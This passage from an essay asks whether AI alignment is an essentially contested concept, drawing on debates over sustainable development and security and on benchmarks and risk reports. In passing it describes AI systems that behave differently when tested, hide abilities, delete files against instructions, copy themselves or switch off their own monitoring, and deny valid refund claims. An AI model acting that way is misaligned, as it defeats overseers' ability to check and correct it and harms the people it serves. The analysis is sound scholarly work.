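Measurement has narrowed some disputes. UNRIC reports that nearly a billion more people have gained access to clean water since 2015, so people no longer need to argue about whether access has improved. But a headline percentage counts every target equally, so a gain in sanitation can offset a decline in ocean life, much as the weak test lets one kind of capital make up for the loss of another. Someone who favours strong sustainability would ask whether each environmental target had been met, and would not accept the percentage as a measure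 of sustainability.

Measurement has also started a new dispute about whether the Goals define sustainability correctly. Takala and Häyry (2023), in *Justainability*, argue that sustainability is properly "an existential moral ideal", and that defining it by 17 goals changes its core idea. Talenti (2024) finds that people now understand sustainable development mainly through the Goals, yet still calls the concept "a fuzzy creature".

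Agreement on the core has not been permanent either. The Solutions Network reports that most countries remain committed to the Goals, but that the United States now actively opposes sustainable development itself. Jacobs's first level of meaning therefore depends on continuing political support, which a powerful country can withdraw.

### How far alignment is similar

Alignment resembles sustainable development in several ways, but differs in the first two rows of this table.

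| | Sustainable development | AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Core text | The Brundtland definition | None with similar authority |
| What people judge | How a country or the world develops | A model's behaviour, its effects on society, or a future system's aims |
| What they rank differently | Growth, environment, social justice | Reliability, social effects, avoiding takeover |
| A central question of fact | Can machines replace what nature provides? | Does making models more accurate also help them to deceive? |
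| A central question of value | What may people now use up or destroy? | How much risk is acceptable for a more useful system? |
| Measurement | Targets that governments negotiated | Mostly tests that developers and researchers choose |

No text on alignment has as wide a following as the Brundtland definition. MIRI's 2014 agenda and Christiano's definition each express one party's conception. Stuart Russell's proposal is more widely accepted, but researchers in AI ethics do not commonly start from it.

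Nearly everyone would accept a statement such as "AI systems should serve purposes people would endorse on reflection." Unlike the Brundtland definition, this statement gives no group's needs priority and sets no limits, so a company could hardly violate it. The three ideals that Jha and colleagues distinguish also differ on what is being aligned. In Jacobs's terms, the dispute over alignment therefore begins at the first level. This may change, since people had argued about growth and the environment long before the commission gave them a common text in 1987.

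The two terms are more alike in what happened when experts tried to measure them. Jacobs describes how some economists arrived at weak sustainability. They began by aiming to maintain natural capital, and gave it a value in money. Next they asked why only natural capital should count, and added machines and buildings. Finally they replaced capital with the welfare it produces. Each step seemed reasonable, but by the end a country could count as sustainable while doing more and more damage to nature. InstructGPT's developers made similar substitutions, replacing what users want with what contractors preferred, and then with the scores of a reward model. A critic of either measure can accept every number and still say that the measure no longer reflects the original concern.

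The analogy is weakest when somebody has to build something. The officials Connelly interviewed could work on the same programme, with one protecting woodland while another helped unemployed people. A chatbot's developers, however, have to release a particular model, which will either find the gambler his betting site or refuse. The difference is not absolute, since a country must also decide whether to fell a particular forest, and a developer can give a model different instructions for different customers. But one model may apply the same ranking of obedience and welfare in millions of conversations, including those with people who would rank them the other way.

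Alignment is also difficult to measure because an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently during it, so better indicators might not reveal how it behaves the rest of the time. Governments may manipulate environmental statistics, but a forest does not grow differently when someone surveys it. Nobody can yet test the superhuman systems that people concerned about takeover fear most, whereas both sides in the dispute over forests can examine one.

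## What the dispute over "security" shows

Scholars of national security often did without a definition of security, whereas governments agreed on a definition of sustainable development and then disputed what it required. Barry Buzan, who studies international relations, defended the lack of a definition by calling security essentially contested. The political scientist David Baldwin checked that description against Gallie's conditions and concluded that scholars had simply failed to explain what they meant. As a remedy, he proposed seven questions, which people can also ask about a claim that an AI system is aligned.

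### An attractive name

Around 1950, Americans were debating the St. Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route between the Atlantic and the Great Lakes. The project was mainly economic, but its supporters talked about its military value, and some opponents stressed that an enemy could attack it. In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, Arnold Wolfers (1952) argued that this showed how the "national interest", which had suggested economic welfare during the Depression, had come to mean national security. He warned that such phrases may let everyone give a favoured policy "an attractive and possibly deceptive name".

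Wolfers thought the phrase "national security" had some meaning, since we know roughly what people mean when they complain that their government neglects it. He described security in an objective sense as the absence of threats to "acquired values", which are things a nation already has and wants to keep, such as its independence. In a subjective sense, it is the absence of fear that those values will be attacked. A nation can be afraid without being in much danger. When France asked for extra guarantees after the First World War, other members of the League of Nations suspected it of exaggerating the threat.

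Wolfers complained that people demanded security without saying how much they wanted or how to get it. In 1919 the French believed that only military superiority would protect them from Germany, while President Wilson hoped that fair treatment would remove Germany's reasons to attack. A statesman who resolves to put national security first still has to choose between these policies. More security also requires sacrifices, such as less welfare spending or a longer period of military service. Wolfers therefore held that anyone who calls for more security is making a moral judgment, knowingly or not.

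### From armies to people and forests

Buzan (1984), in *Peace, Power, and Security*, wanted to apply the word "security" to more than states. He thought his field was stuck between scholars of power, who asked how a state could gain an advantage over its rivals, and scholars of peace, who hoped to abolish weapons. "Security" could include what was useful in both views, because individuals, states and the international system can all be more or less secure.

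These kinds of security can conflict. Suppose a country buys missiles to deter its neighbour, and the neighbour is alarmed and buys missiles too. The first country acted for national security, but the region may now be more dangerous. Buzan believed that peace, power and security each contain contradictions that prevent a universally accepted definition. He called all three essentially contested, and wrote that trying to define such concepts strictly "misunderstands their function". They mark out lasting areas of concern, and he considered the ambiguity of "security" an asset once people apply the term beyond the nation.

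Other people were already widening the term. *National, Societal, and Human Security* (Daase, 2010) describes how the thing to be protected changed from the state to society and then to the individual. The range of dangers that counted as security threats also grew. After the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, governments worried about access to resources as well as invasion, and in 1987 the Brundtland report described environmental threats to security. In the 1990s a United Nations report proposed "human security", which, according to *Against security*, covered food, health and community life.

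Some scholars thought this had gone too far. Smith (1999), in *The Increasing Insecurity of Security Studies*, quotes Dan Deudney's warning that if every large-scale evil counts as a threat to national security, "we shall soon drain the term of any meaning". Stephen Walt feared that adding poverty and the environment to the field would destroy its coherence and make those problems harder to solve. Smith welcomed the change because he had come to think the older field took its picture of the world for granted.

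### Baldwin's reply

Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, doubts that security meets two of Gallie's requirements. One is that the concept must be appraisive. Security may be appraisive for neorealists such as Kenneth Waltz, who explain the behaviour of states by the absence of any government above them and regard security as a state's highest goal. For them, a secure state is a successful one, like a champion team. But Wolfers observed that states value security to different degrees, and that some would risk it for conquest. On his view, calling one state more secure than another does not praise it, just as saying that it has more land does not. Baldwin leaves the question open, arguing only that people who call security essentially contested have overlooked it.

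As with "aligned", the answer seems to depend on how people use the word. Baldwin treats "security" as a description of states, but people also apply it to policies. A politician who says that national security requires a canal is recommending the canal.

The other requirement is that people dispute the concept and defend their own use of it against others. Baldwin found very little of this. Writers on security often gave no definition, and those who did rarely explained why it was better than another. Neorealists ignored Wolfers's account instead of arguing with it. People often argued in public about whether to treat crime or budget deficits as security issues, but Baldwin excluded these arguments, arguing that Gallie had ruled out practical disputes that reflect interests or tastes. This is a harsh reading of Gallie, who accepted that some practical disputes are of this kind but used the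 political argument over democracy as one of his main examples. The concept could also have been contestable in 1997 even though few scholars were debating it.

Baldwin next argues that even if security is essentially contested, scholars should still define it as clearly as possible, because each party to such a dispute claims to understand the concept better than its rivals do. He also denies that the missiles reveal a contradiction in the concept. The purchase made one country more secure and its neighbour less secure, and both statements can be true. Most of what Buzan calls contradictions are conflicts between people or states, which researchers can observe. Baldwin concludes that security is "a confused or inadequately explicated concept".

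He does not object to a weak version of Gallie's idea, in which some definitions are better than others but none is the best. His own work would be pointless, however, if "essentially contested" meant that no definition is better than any other.

Later writers have disagreed about whether Baldwin was right. Smith, writing two years after him, described the whole field as "far more 'essentially contested'" than it had been in the 1970s, and said that people with rival interests now fought over what counts as security. If so, the debate that Baldwin could not find had begun. But Smith uses Gallie's phrase loosely, to mean that members of the field no longer share basic assumptions. Welch, in *Security*, sides with Baldwin and calls the word "poorly theorized and over-contested".

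Other critics doubt that anyone can clarify security without taking a political position. A book review published by the Carnegie Council describes security as a "derivative concept", meaning that an account of it depends on answers to more basic questions of political theory. Someone who thinks states exist to protect individual rights and someone who values the nation for its own sake will have different ideas of what to secure. Baldwin would let each researcher choose whose security to study, but on this view that choice already reflects a political theory.

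### Seven questions

Baldwin defines security as "a low probability of damage to acquired values". He prefers this to Wolfers's "absence of threats" because of cases like earthquakes. A building code does nothing to prevent an earthquake, but it makes people more secure by reducing the damage. Anyone who uses the definition can then specify up to seven things:

1. **For whom?** The answer may be one person, a state or all of humanity.
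2. **For which values?** These may include physical safety, wealth, independence and peace of mind.
3. **How much?** Nobody can be absolutely secure, so security is a matter of degree.
4. **From what threats?** During the Cold War, people who spoke of the "Communist threat" often did not say whether they meant armies, ideas or economic pressure.
5. **By what means?** Military force is only one of them.
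6. **At what cost?** A government cannot spend the same money on security and on something else.
7. **Over what period?** A high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may protect someone from the neighbours this year, but in the long run it may be better to befriend them.

The first two answers are enough to define the concept, and the last three matter when people compare policies. Baldwin does not expect anyone to give all seven every time. He also warns against answering too broadly, because security against threats to everything a state values is almost the same as national welfare.

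Baldwin's questions about degree and cost reflect his view that security is one good among many. Prehistoric people sheltered in caves but gave up some of that safety to go out and find food. More security is worth less to those who already have plenty, just as a glass of water is worth less to someone drowning in a lake than to someone stranded in a desert. Baldwin therefore objects to definitions that include only urgent or drastic dangers, because they rule out minor security threats and presuppose that security matters more than whatever else the money could buy.

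### Security as a political act

Ole Wæver thinks that people who use the word "security" mainly convey urgency. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, he compares saying "security" to making a promise or naming a ship, where a person does something by speaking. When a state's representative calls a development a security problem, they claim a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. Wæver calls this securitisation. The claim is powerful because a threat to a state's survival seems to take priority over its other problems, which would no longer matter if the state ceased to exist.

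Wæver's main example is Eastern Europe during the Cold War, where communist governments could treat almost any contact with the West as a threat to the system. Western politicians who wanted change tried to reassure these governments so that they would handle more issues through ordinary politics, an aim Wæver sums up as "less security, more politics!" In 1989 the governments' old method failed because nobody in the ruling elites was willing to issue the call to order. Wæver also doubts that environmentalists gain by calling pollution a security problem. The word may attract attention and money, but it suggests that the state must defend itself against an enemy, and most pollution is unintentional.

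Wæver goes further and says that something is a security problem, by definition, when elites declare it to be one. This makes it hard to say that a government is ever mistaken. A town below sea level is in danger of flooding whatever ministers call it, and Baldwin's definition allows a critic to say that they have exaggerated or ignored the danger. Daase has a different doubt, because he attributes the widening of "security" to many people's use of the word over decades, as citizens who no longer feared invasion began to demand protection from other things. Wæver's account is most convincing about what officials achieve by using the word, and it need not replace a definition of the condition they are talking about.

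Calling a problem "alignment" suggests who should handle it, much as calling it "security" assigns it to the state, but the effect is weaker. Suppose an airline's AI customer service agent tells people with valid claims that they are not entitled to refunds. If the airline calls this an alignment problem, it suggests that engineers should correct the agent by training it. A consumer group might instead call it a failure to pay debts, which is a matter for a regulator or a court.

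But speaking of alignment does not give the airline a right to break the usual rules. The closest parallel to securitisation is the argument that humanity must solve alignment before it attends to anything else, especially when the speaker goes on to demand emergency powers over AI research. Even then, the demand rests mostly on the fear of an AI takeover, and the speaker could make it in the name of "AI safety" instead. Calling a system "aligned" usually has the opposite effect, because people take it to mean that no special measures are needed.

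### One agent, seven answers

If the airline retrained its agent and announced, "This customer-service agent is aligned," Baldwin's questions would need slight changes to fit the claim, because they would concern a match with what people want instead of protection from damage.

| Question | A possible answer | What people can check | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| With whom? | The airline and its customers | Whose wishes prevail when they conflict | Whose wishes ought to prevail |
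| With which of their values? | Correct refunds and honest answers | Whether refunds follow the rules and answers are true | Whether the refund rules are fair |
| How closely? | It wrongly refuses no more than 1% of valid claims | The actual rate | Whether 1% is low enough |
| Despite what dangers? | Unclear rules, and customers who try to trick it | How often each leads to a mistake | Which mistakes matter most |
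| By what means? | Training, and staff who read conversations | Whether these reduce mistakes | Whether staff should read private messages |
| At what cost? | £10,000 a month | The amount | Whether it is worth paying, and who should pay |
| Over what period? | Until the refund rules change | Whether performance declines before then | How long the airline must keep checking |

Once somebody has chosen an answer, whether the agent meets it is a descriptive question. Even a customer who hates the airline could agree that the agent refuses only 1% of valid claims. Choosing the answers requires value judgements, though some questions require more of them than others. Tests can help greatly to identify the likely dangers, but no test can show whether a customer's wishes should count as much as the airline's.

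Baldwin regards "How much is enough?" as a question economists know how to answer. Suppose customers make 10,000 valid claims a month and the agent wrongly refuses 500 of them. If the airline spends £10,000 a month on staff to check the agent's decisions, wrong refusals fall to 100. A second £10,000 reduces them to 20. The first £10,000 prevents 400 wrong refusals at £25 each, and the second prevents 80 at £125 each.

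If the average refund is £90, a regulator who compares the cost of checking with what customers lose would require the first sum but not the second. An airline that cared only about its own money and expected no complaints would pay neither, because it keeps £90 whenever the agent wrongly refuses a claim. Someone who believes a company must pay its debts at any expense would insist on both. Economists can calculate what each improvement costs, but the right amount depends on whose losses count, which is Baldwin's first question.

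His list also leaves out the thing being aligned, which Jha and colleagues want every claim of alignment to name. The airline may have bought a language model from another company and instructed it to discourage claims. The model would then be doing what the airline told it, while the agent as a whole cheated the customers.

### If Buzan is right, and if Baldwin is

If alignment is like security as Buzan sees it, no set of answers will ever become the accepted meaning of "aligned", and researchers should not wait for one. The word would mark an area of concern shared by people who study chatbots, institutions and future systems. But Baldwin's reply to Buzan also applies to alignment. When an agent serves the airline at its customers' expense, the conflict is between the airline and its customers, so it does not show that the concept is contradictory. The ambiguity of "alignment" could be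 useful if it brought different groups into the same discussion, but it has not been much use so far, as most researchers in AI ethics and AI safety still ignore each other's work.

If Baldwin is right, much of the dispute about alignment comes from claims that nobody has specified. Researchers could replace many of these claims with statements like the ones in the table, and argue openly about whose wishes should prevail and what sacrifices are acceptable. This would be more thorough than splitting "alignment" into several terms, since even a narrow term like "intent alignment" leaves open how reliable a system must be, and for how long.

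The history of "security" suggests that people may not take this advice. Wolfers asked for specifications in 1952, Baldwin repeated the request 45 years later, and Welch was still complaining after that. A politician who benefits from an attractive term has little reason to define it precisely. A company that sells an "aligned" product also has little reason to do so, unless its customers or a regulator insist.

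Buzan and Baldwin would also interpret the remaining disagreements differently. Suppose the airline publishes all its answers, and a consumer group replies that an agent that cheats one customer in a hundred is not aligned. Baldwin would say the two sides now understand each other and disagree about how many mistakes are acceptable, while Buzan would say they are still disputing what alignment is. Either way, the airline has to defend the 1% figure, and it cannot do so by appealing to the definition of "aligned".

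## Choosing research targets while the meaning stays in dispute

The airline can set a 1% limit on wrong refusals and test whether its agent stays within it, even though people disagree about what "aligned" means. Many researchers hope for more. They speak of "solving" alignment, and some want AI development to stop until someone does. If people will always dispute what alignment is, solving it may seem impossible.

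### Whether a permanent dispute makes alignment unsolvable

*Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares alignment to marriage and to peace between nations. People maintain these by constant adjustment, and nobody expects a research paper to make them permanent. LaCroix also calls talk of solving alignment a category mistake, but for a different reason. He thinks "the value alignment problem" names a whole class of problems, which arise when people delegate tasks to AI systems whose objectives are wrong or whose workings they cannot see. Problems in such a class may be solved individually, as doctors cure particular diseases.

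A commenter on the forum post replied that an automated system good at managing and negotiating would itself be a solution. This is a fair point, since a thermostat solves the problem of keeping a room warm even though it never stops adjusting the heating. But someone has to choose the temperature, and the commenter's definition similarly requires the system to act in someone's general best interest without specifying whose.

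Großmann argues that alignment is "neither solvable nor sufficient". He claims that alignment has no clear definition, that nobody can guarantee it even after defining it, and that achieving it would not necessarily prevent harm.

He gives several reasons for the lack of a definition: people disagree about what the target should be, they may not know what they want or what an action will cause, and the target can change. Suppose an AI system helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. If a new disease later turns out to rely on a similar interaction, the same ability could help someone do harm. So whether the system should have helped depends on a fact that nobody knew at the time.

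This is partly why Großmann demands that developers set the target in advance. If every bad outcome counted as misalignment, we could use the term to explain any failure after the fact but not to predict one. A harmless outcome doesn't prove alignment either, since an agent might delete a company's backup files against instructions and cause no harm only because nobody needed them that week.

The system itself can also change the target, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". Suppose 30% of customers in a survey want an assistant to read their email without asking, and the company lets it anyway. In a second survey two years later, 70% approve. The assistant helped produce that approval, so the second survey doesn't show that the company was right. But the customers may also have learned from experience that they like it. The company could judge the assistant by the original target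 and report the change in opinion separately.

Großmann's second claim is that alignment is hard or impossible to guarantee. For simple neural networks, checking an alignment property over every possible input is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all cases quickly. For systems that can carry out any computation, no general method exists. Testing cannot provide a guarantee either, because a finite number of tests cannot cover an unlimited range of inputs. Rare failures also add up, so a model that fails once in a million conversations will fail 100 times a day if it has 100 million conversations a day.

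Third, he claims that well-behaved systems can cause harm together. In an experiment he describes, Shen and colleagues built organisations of AI agents from models trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. These organisations achieved business goals better than single agents did, but followed the constitution's ethical principles less well. Harm can also come from the number of users. An assistant that helps one resident write a letter objecting to a building plan serves that resident, but 100,000 such letters may overwhelm the planning office.

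The second and third claims do not depend on any dispute about meaning, because the mathematical limits and the pile of letters would remain even if everyone adopted one definition. The claims also do not show that every target is out of reach. The limits apply to general guarantees, and Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. LaCroix gives the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its objective is easy to state precisely, and few people have a direct stake in it.

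If the dispute over what alignment means is permanent, there can be no final definition, and so no result that all parties must accept as the end of the problem. Researchers can still reach a target that somebody has stated. The practical difficulty is choosing targets worth reaching when people will go on disagreeing about them.

### Naming the system, the target and the principal

Jha and colleagues want researchers to name the thing being aligned and the standard it has to meet. LaCroix would add the principal, the person for whom the system is supposed to be aligned. He distinguishes between people who build, use or profit from a system and people it affects, though one person may belong to both groups.

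Suppose a company announces that it has improved the alignment of its tutoring software. It could say instead that the software now gives away the answer in 2% of lessons, down from 10%, as teachers had asked. People who disagree with the change could then say what they object to. Pupils who want to finish their homework quickly might not call it an improvement, and some parents might prefer more help for struggling children.

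Researchers also need to separate the property they are measuring from the worry that motivates them. Jha and colleagues discuss "gradual disempowerment", the fear that people will slowly lose influence as AI systems take over what they do. Nobody can measure this in a laboratory, but researchers can measure "sycophancy", a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. A less sycophantic model might help users keep their own judgement, but it might also disempower them by giving the model's developer power to override their beliefs. A researcher who says only that she works on disempowerment has not said which of these effects she is trying to produce.

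A precise claim can still be about the wrong thing. A developer can choose the principal who is easiest to please, and the claim won't show whether that choice was fair. LaCroix also points out that a system with a perfectly specified objective may fail because nobody can observe what it is doing. But naming the principal at least lets readers see who was left out. A reader told that the tutoring software satisfies teachers can ask what the company did about the pupils.

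### How a target becomes data

Developers who train a model on human judgements have to turn their target into instructions for the judges. Kirk and colleagues classify these instructions by two choices developers make. Developers may ask about quality in general ("broad") or about named traits such as honesty ("specific"). They may also define these qualities in detailed guidelines ("prescriptive") or let the judges interpret them ("descriptive").

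| | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | Judges choose the best summary of a text, following detailed guidance on what makes a summary good | Internet users say which of two chatbot answers is better |
| **Specific** | Judges rate an answer's safety using objectives that Google derived from its AI principles | Judges decide which answer is more helpful or harmless, as they understand the words |

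The choice affects how developers interpret disagreement between judges. Suppose six out of ten judges consider a joke about religion harmful. Under a prescriptive approach, the other four have probably misunderstood the guidelines, and the developers can go with the majority. Under a descriptive approach, the split is part of what the developers wanted to learn, and they would lose that information by taking a majority vote. Kirk and colleagues found both attitudes on one page of a paper by Ziegler and colleagues, who called the evaluation of summaries subjective but also referred to "noise" in the judgements. Ziegler and colleagues added that averaging more judgements would not resolve every difficulty.

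A prescriptive approach suits developers who want a model to follow one policy, while a descriptive approach suits those who want to record a range of opinion. Letting the judges decide gives the decision to whoever happened to take part, though it may look more democratic. Kirk and colleagues note that some widely used datasets rely on the judges' own interpretations without accounting for who the judges are.

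Since 2023, researchers have developed more ways to preserve disagreement. LaCroix describes the "Habermas Machine", which imitates a democratic debate where people compare and revise their views. He also describes methods that represent a range of acceptable opinions instead of a single best one. But he finds that companies' standard training still tends to average people's judgements, because a single consistent style of answer is easier to sell and to produce on a large scale.

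Safety tests also tend to simplify. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 tests and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale.

Yu and colleagues show how much a pass rate can leave out. They multiply the proportion of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are:

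estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

In one test, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and hateful or toxic content 0.14%. Multiplying the share of each kind that the model didn't refuse by how common that kind is gives an estimate of 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm (0.022 × 0.0005) and about 69 per million for hateful content (0.049 × 0.0014). The estimated exposure differs about sixfold, even though the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points. A developer still can't decide which problem to work on first from these estimates alone, since one bad answer to a suicidal person may matter more than six hateful ones.

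### Written specifications

Some developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In Dworkin's terms, such a document sets out the company's conception of good behaviour. A critic can understand the document and still say that it requires the wrong thing, by appealing to the concept of good behaviour.

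Early versions of this approach left much undefined. According to Kirk and colleagues, some of the principles in Anthropic's 2022 research were instructions to identify ways in which an answer was "harmful, unethical, or socially biased," with no definition of these words. Since the AI system applied the principles, the developers were relying on whatever it had learned about how people use these words.

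When a company publishes a specification, it gives outsiders a target set in advance. Shen and colleagues, for example, judged groups of agents against Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They could test whether the agents followed the constitution without having to agree with it.

Companies can also revise their specifications, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. This is useful when a new kind of system raises questions that nobody had considered, but it also lets a company improve its results without improving its model. If a model breaks a rule in 5% of tests and the company deletes the rule, the failure rate falls to zero. Companies could prevent this by dating each version, explaining every change and judging a model by the version in force when it acted. They could also keep running the old tests for a while, so that people who preferred the old rule could see whether models now break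 it more often.

### Work that several groups want

Researchers can avoid some disputes by choosing work that people with different ideals of alignment all value. Jha and colleagues suggest filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models, but reducing sycophancy is more divisive.

| Intervention | Task reliability | Social judiciousness | Takeover avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter training data | Little cost if the filter spares useful knowledge | Can remove abusive or misleading text | Can remove knowledge that would help a hostile system |
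| Reduce sycophancy | More accurate answers, though some users prefer flattery | Fewer people confirmed in false beliefs, but more influence for the developer | Risky if the model also learns more about its own situation |
| Have outsiders evaluate models | Can find unreliable behaviour | Useful if evaluators test for social harms | Useful if evaluators test for dangerous abilities |

*Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* describes how users' positive feedback on flattering answers made an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o too sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update, although many users had rated it highly.

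Even filtering training data isn't entirely neutral, because people may agree to do it but disagree about what to remove. A filter that deletes racist text may also delete historical records of racism, and a model that has never seen an insult may be bad at recognising one. Großmann adds that useful and harmful abilities often depend on the same knowledge. He imagines a model that is asked to build a secure chat program, detects a previously unknown flaw in widely used encryption software, and avoids it with an unusual workaround. The workaround isn't an attack, but it may show an attacker where the flaw is.

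A more general objection is that the research everyone supports may not be the most important. If only one group has noticed a danger, the others will not vote to study it. People who fear an AI takeover would say they were in this position for years, and people who study discrimination could say the same of their position at many technology companies. A funding body could therefore spend part of its money on projects with wide support and reserve the rest for projects that only one group considers essential.

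### Keeping measures that conflict

Researchers who cannot agree on one measure could use several, even if no system can satisfy them all. Dai and Xiao (2025) argue in *Embracing Contradiction* that such conflicts are a benefit. Rival measures of fairness, like those in the COMPAS case, reflect different moral views, so dropping one excludes the people who hold that view. Each measure also captures only part of a complex idea, much as an intelligence test leaves out some of what people mean by "intelligent".

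Political neutrality is one example. Researchers tried several approximations to it on nine language models, using 7,314 political questions. Refusing to answer was perfectly safe, so someone who saw only the safety score would have chosen the model that refused, even though refusing was not very useful. Presenting a range of reasonable views was fair but could give people too much to read.

Dai and Xiao also argue that conflicting measures can produce better models, because a model trained for one score may learn a shortcut that works only on familiar data. They cite a study of medical images in which a privacy requirement lowered a model's diagnostic score by 2% on the original test data but raised it by 5% at another hospital. This result supports training for more than one goal, but it is weaker evidence for their main claim, because privacy and accuracy are different goals rather than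 rival measures of the same goal.

Dai and Xiao recommend setting a tolerance for each measure to make the approach workable. A program that cannot fully satisfy both sides in the COMPAS dispute may still come close. They report that a study of 18 real datasets found many models that came close to satisfying supposedly incompatible measures of fairness at the same time. They also want each measure to come with a record of whose values it reflects and whose it leaves out.

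Großmann agrees that people can build useful systems this way, but replies that managing competing objectives still requires value judgements. For example, a developer who tolerates a 1% gap on one measure and a 10% gap on another has ranked them, even if she never says so. A company with 20 measures can also advertise only the three on which it does best. It can reduce both problems by publishing every measure and tolerance before it runs the tests, because critics can then argue about the ranking.

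### Settling principles by a fair process

If developers must rank values, they could use a fair process to do so. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this proposal. They argue that two popular targets, human intentions and the rule that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, are incomplete because they give too little guidance to systems that work in many settings and affect many people. They also argue that both targets have the wrong kind of justification. In a society where people hold different beliefs about value, an AI system's behaviour has to be justified to those it affects, and neither target adequately accounts for this. Gabriel and Keeling therefore propose aligning AI with whatever principles emerge from fair processes.

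Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to allocate appointments. Patients, doctors and the clinic's funders could help write the system's rules and meet every year to change them. A patient who has to wait may still dislike the rules, but she can see how they were made and how to challenge them. A school using a similar system would probably have different rules, which the proposal allows.

Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* shows how difficult defining a fair process can be. It argues that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. If a woman in severe pain and a man who needs a routine check both want the last appointment, a process that counts their claims equally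 is unfair to her. But someone has to decide how much stronger her claim is, and the two patients may disagree about that.

Replacing one problem with another can still be progress. People who will never share a religion often accept the same courts, and many accept an election that their party has lost. But they may also disagree about the process. Some will want a vote, others a long discussion, and others a decision by experts, and each may call their own choice the most democratic. A fair process can produce rules that people have reason to accept until they next revise them, but it cannot eliminate contested concepts, since democracy was one of Gallie's main examples of an essentially contested concept.

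### A bounded question about risk

People can sometimes assess a danger without first agreeing on what "alignment" means. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed how likely Anthropic's models were to take misaligned actions on their own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". This question is much narrower than whether the models are aligned, because a model could be rude, biased and unreliable without affecting the answer.

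Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks a similar question into eight claims. Three of them are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it already knows about will probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A critic can accept some of these claims and reject others, which is hard to do with a single statement that a model is aligned.

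The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A question this narrow leaves out most of what concerns people who study unfair loans or biased policing. Someone also has to decide which outcomes are catastrophic and how small a risk counts as low.

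Fixing a threshold in advance helps, but it does not prevent every dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR a large amount of private data, examined the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research itself. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had updated since its previous report. Neither side needed a definition of "aligned" to disagree about this. With a written threshold, outsiders can at least see what changed and argue about whether the evidence meets it.

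### Contestedness as an excuse

People with poor results have an obvious reason to call alignment essentially contested. A company whose chatbot has misled patients can reply that people will always disagree about what alignment means. A researcher whose method has failed can say that it succeeded under another conception of alignment. Gallie's theory can't prevent these replies, but it doesn't justify them either, because the rival teams in his example have to defend their own style of play and show what it can do.

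A reasonable rule would require anyone who appeals to the dispute to state which conception they hold and what would count as failing to meet it. The company could then say that it had promised accurate answers about opening hours but not about medicine, and patients could check whether that was true. Baldwin's questions about security serve the same purpose.

Treating a word's meaning as permanently open still has drawbacks. Aircraft engineers work to agreed standards, and they would probably work less well if they kept debating what safety means. When a stipulated definition meets all of a project's needs, researchers should use it and set the philosophical dispute aside. They have reason to reopen the dispute when the people affected complain that the definition leaves out something important.

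### Whether there is time for a dispute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes that AI could cause human extinction. In a passage Großmann quotes, it says the only reasonable response is to halt development until "the alignment problem has been solved". If the danger is close, researchers need a fixed target now and cannot wait for yearly meetings and rival measures.

Researchers can fix some targets without defining "aligned". For example, a regulator could forbid companies to release any model that copies itself to outside computers or switches off its own monitoring. People who disagree about nearly everything else in alignment could accept this rule. Enforcing it would be harder than writing it, since a model may behave well only while somebody is testing it.

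A halt that lasts until someone solves alignment is harder to specify, because someone must decide when it ends. Without a shared test, the halt may never end, or may end when the most powerful party declares the problem solved. Supporters of a halt could avoid this by naming the evidence that would end it, such as a reliable way to detect whether a model has hidden aims. Their opponents would still disagree, but the disagreement would be about whether that specific evidence was enough.

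Großmann draws the opposite conclusion from urgency. He fears that waiting for a solution that may never come will delay measures people already need, and he would spend money now on making institutions more resilient. For example, developers and public offices could prepare together for large numbers of AI-written applications. Greater resilience would help with many harms, but it would do little against a system that could take control of the offices. He objects that nobody can identify every catastrophe in advance, which is a good reason to prepare for surprises but not to neglect the catastrophes already identified.

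How much to devote to each depends partly on how likely a takeover is and how soon it might happen. People who expect one within a few years have good reason to choose a narrow target and stick to it, even if it leaves out much that they value. They can still set a date to review it, as long as they keep to it until then.
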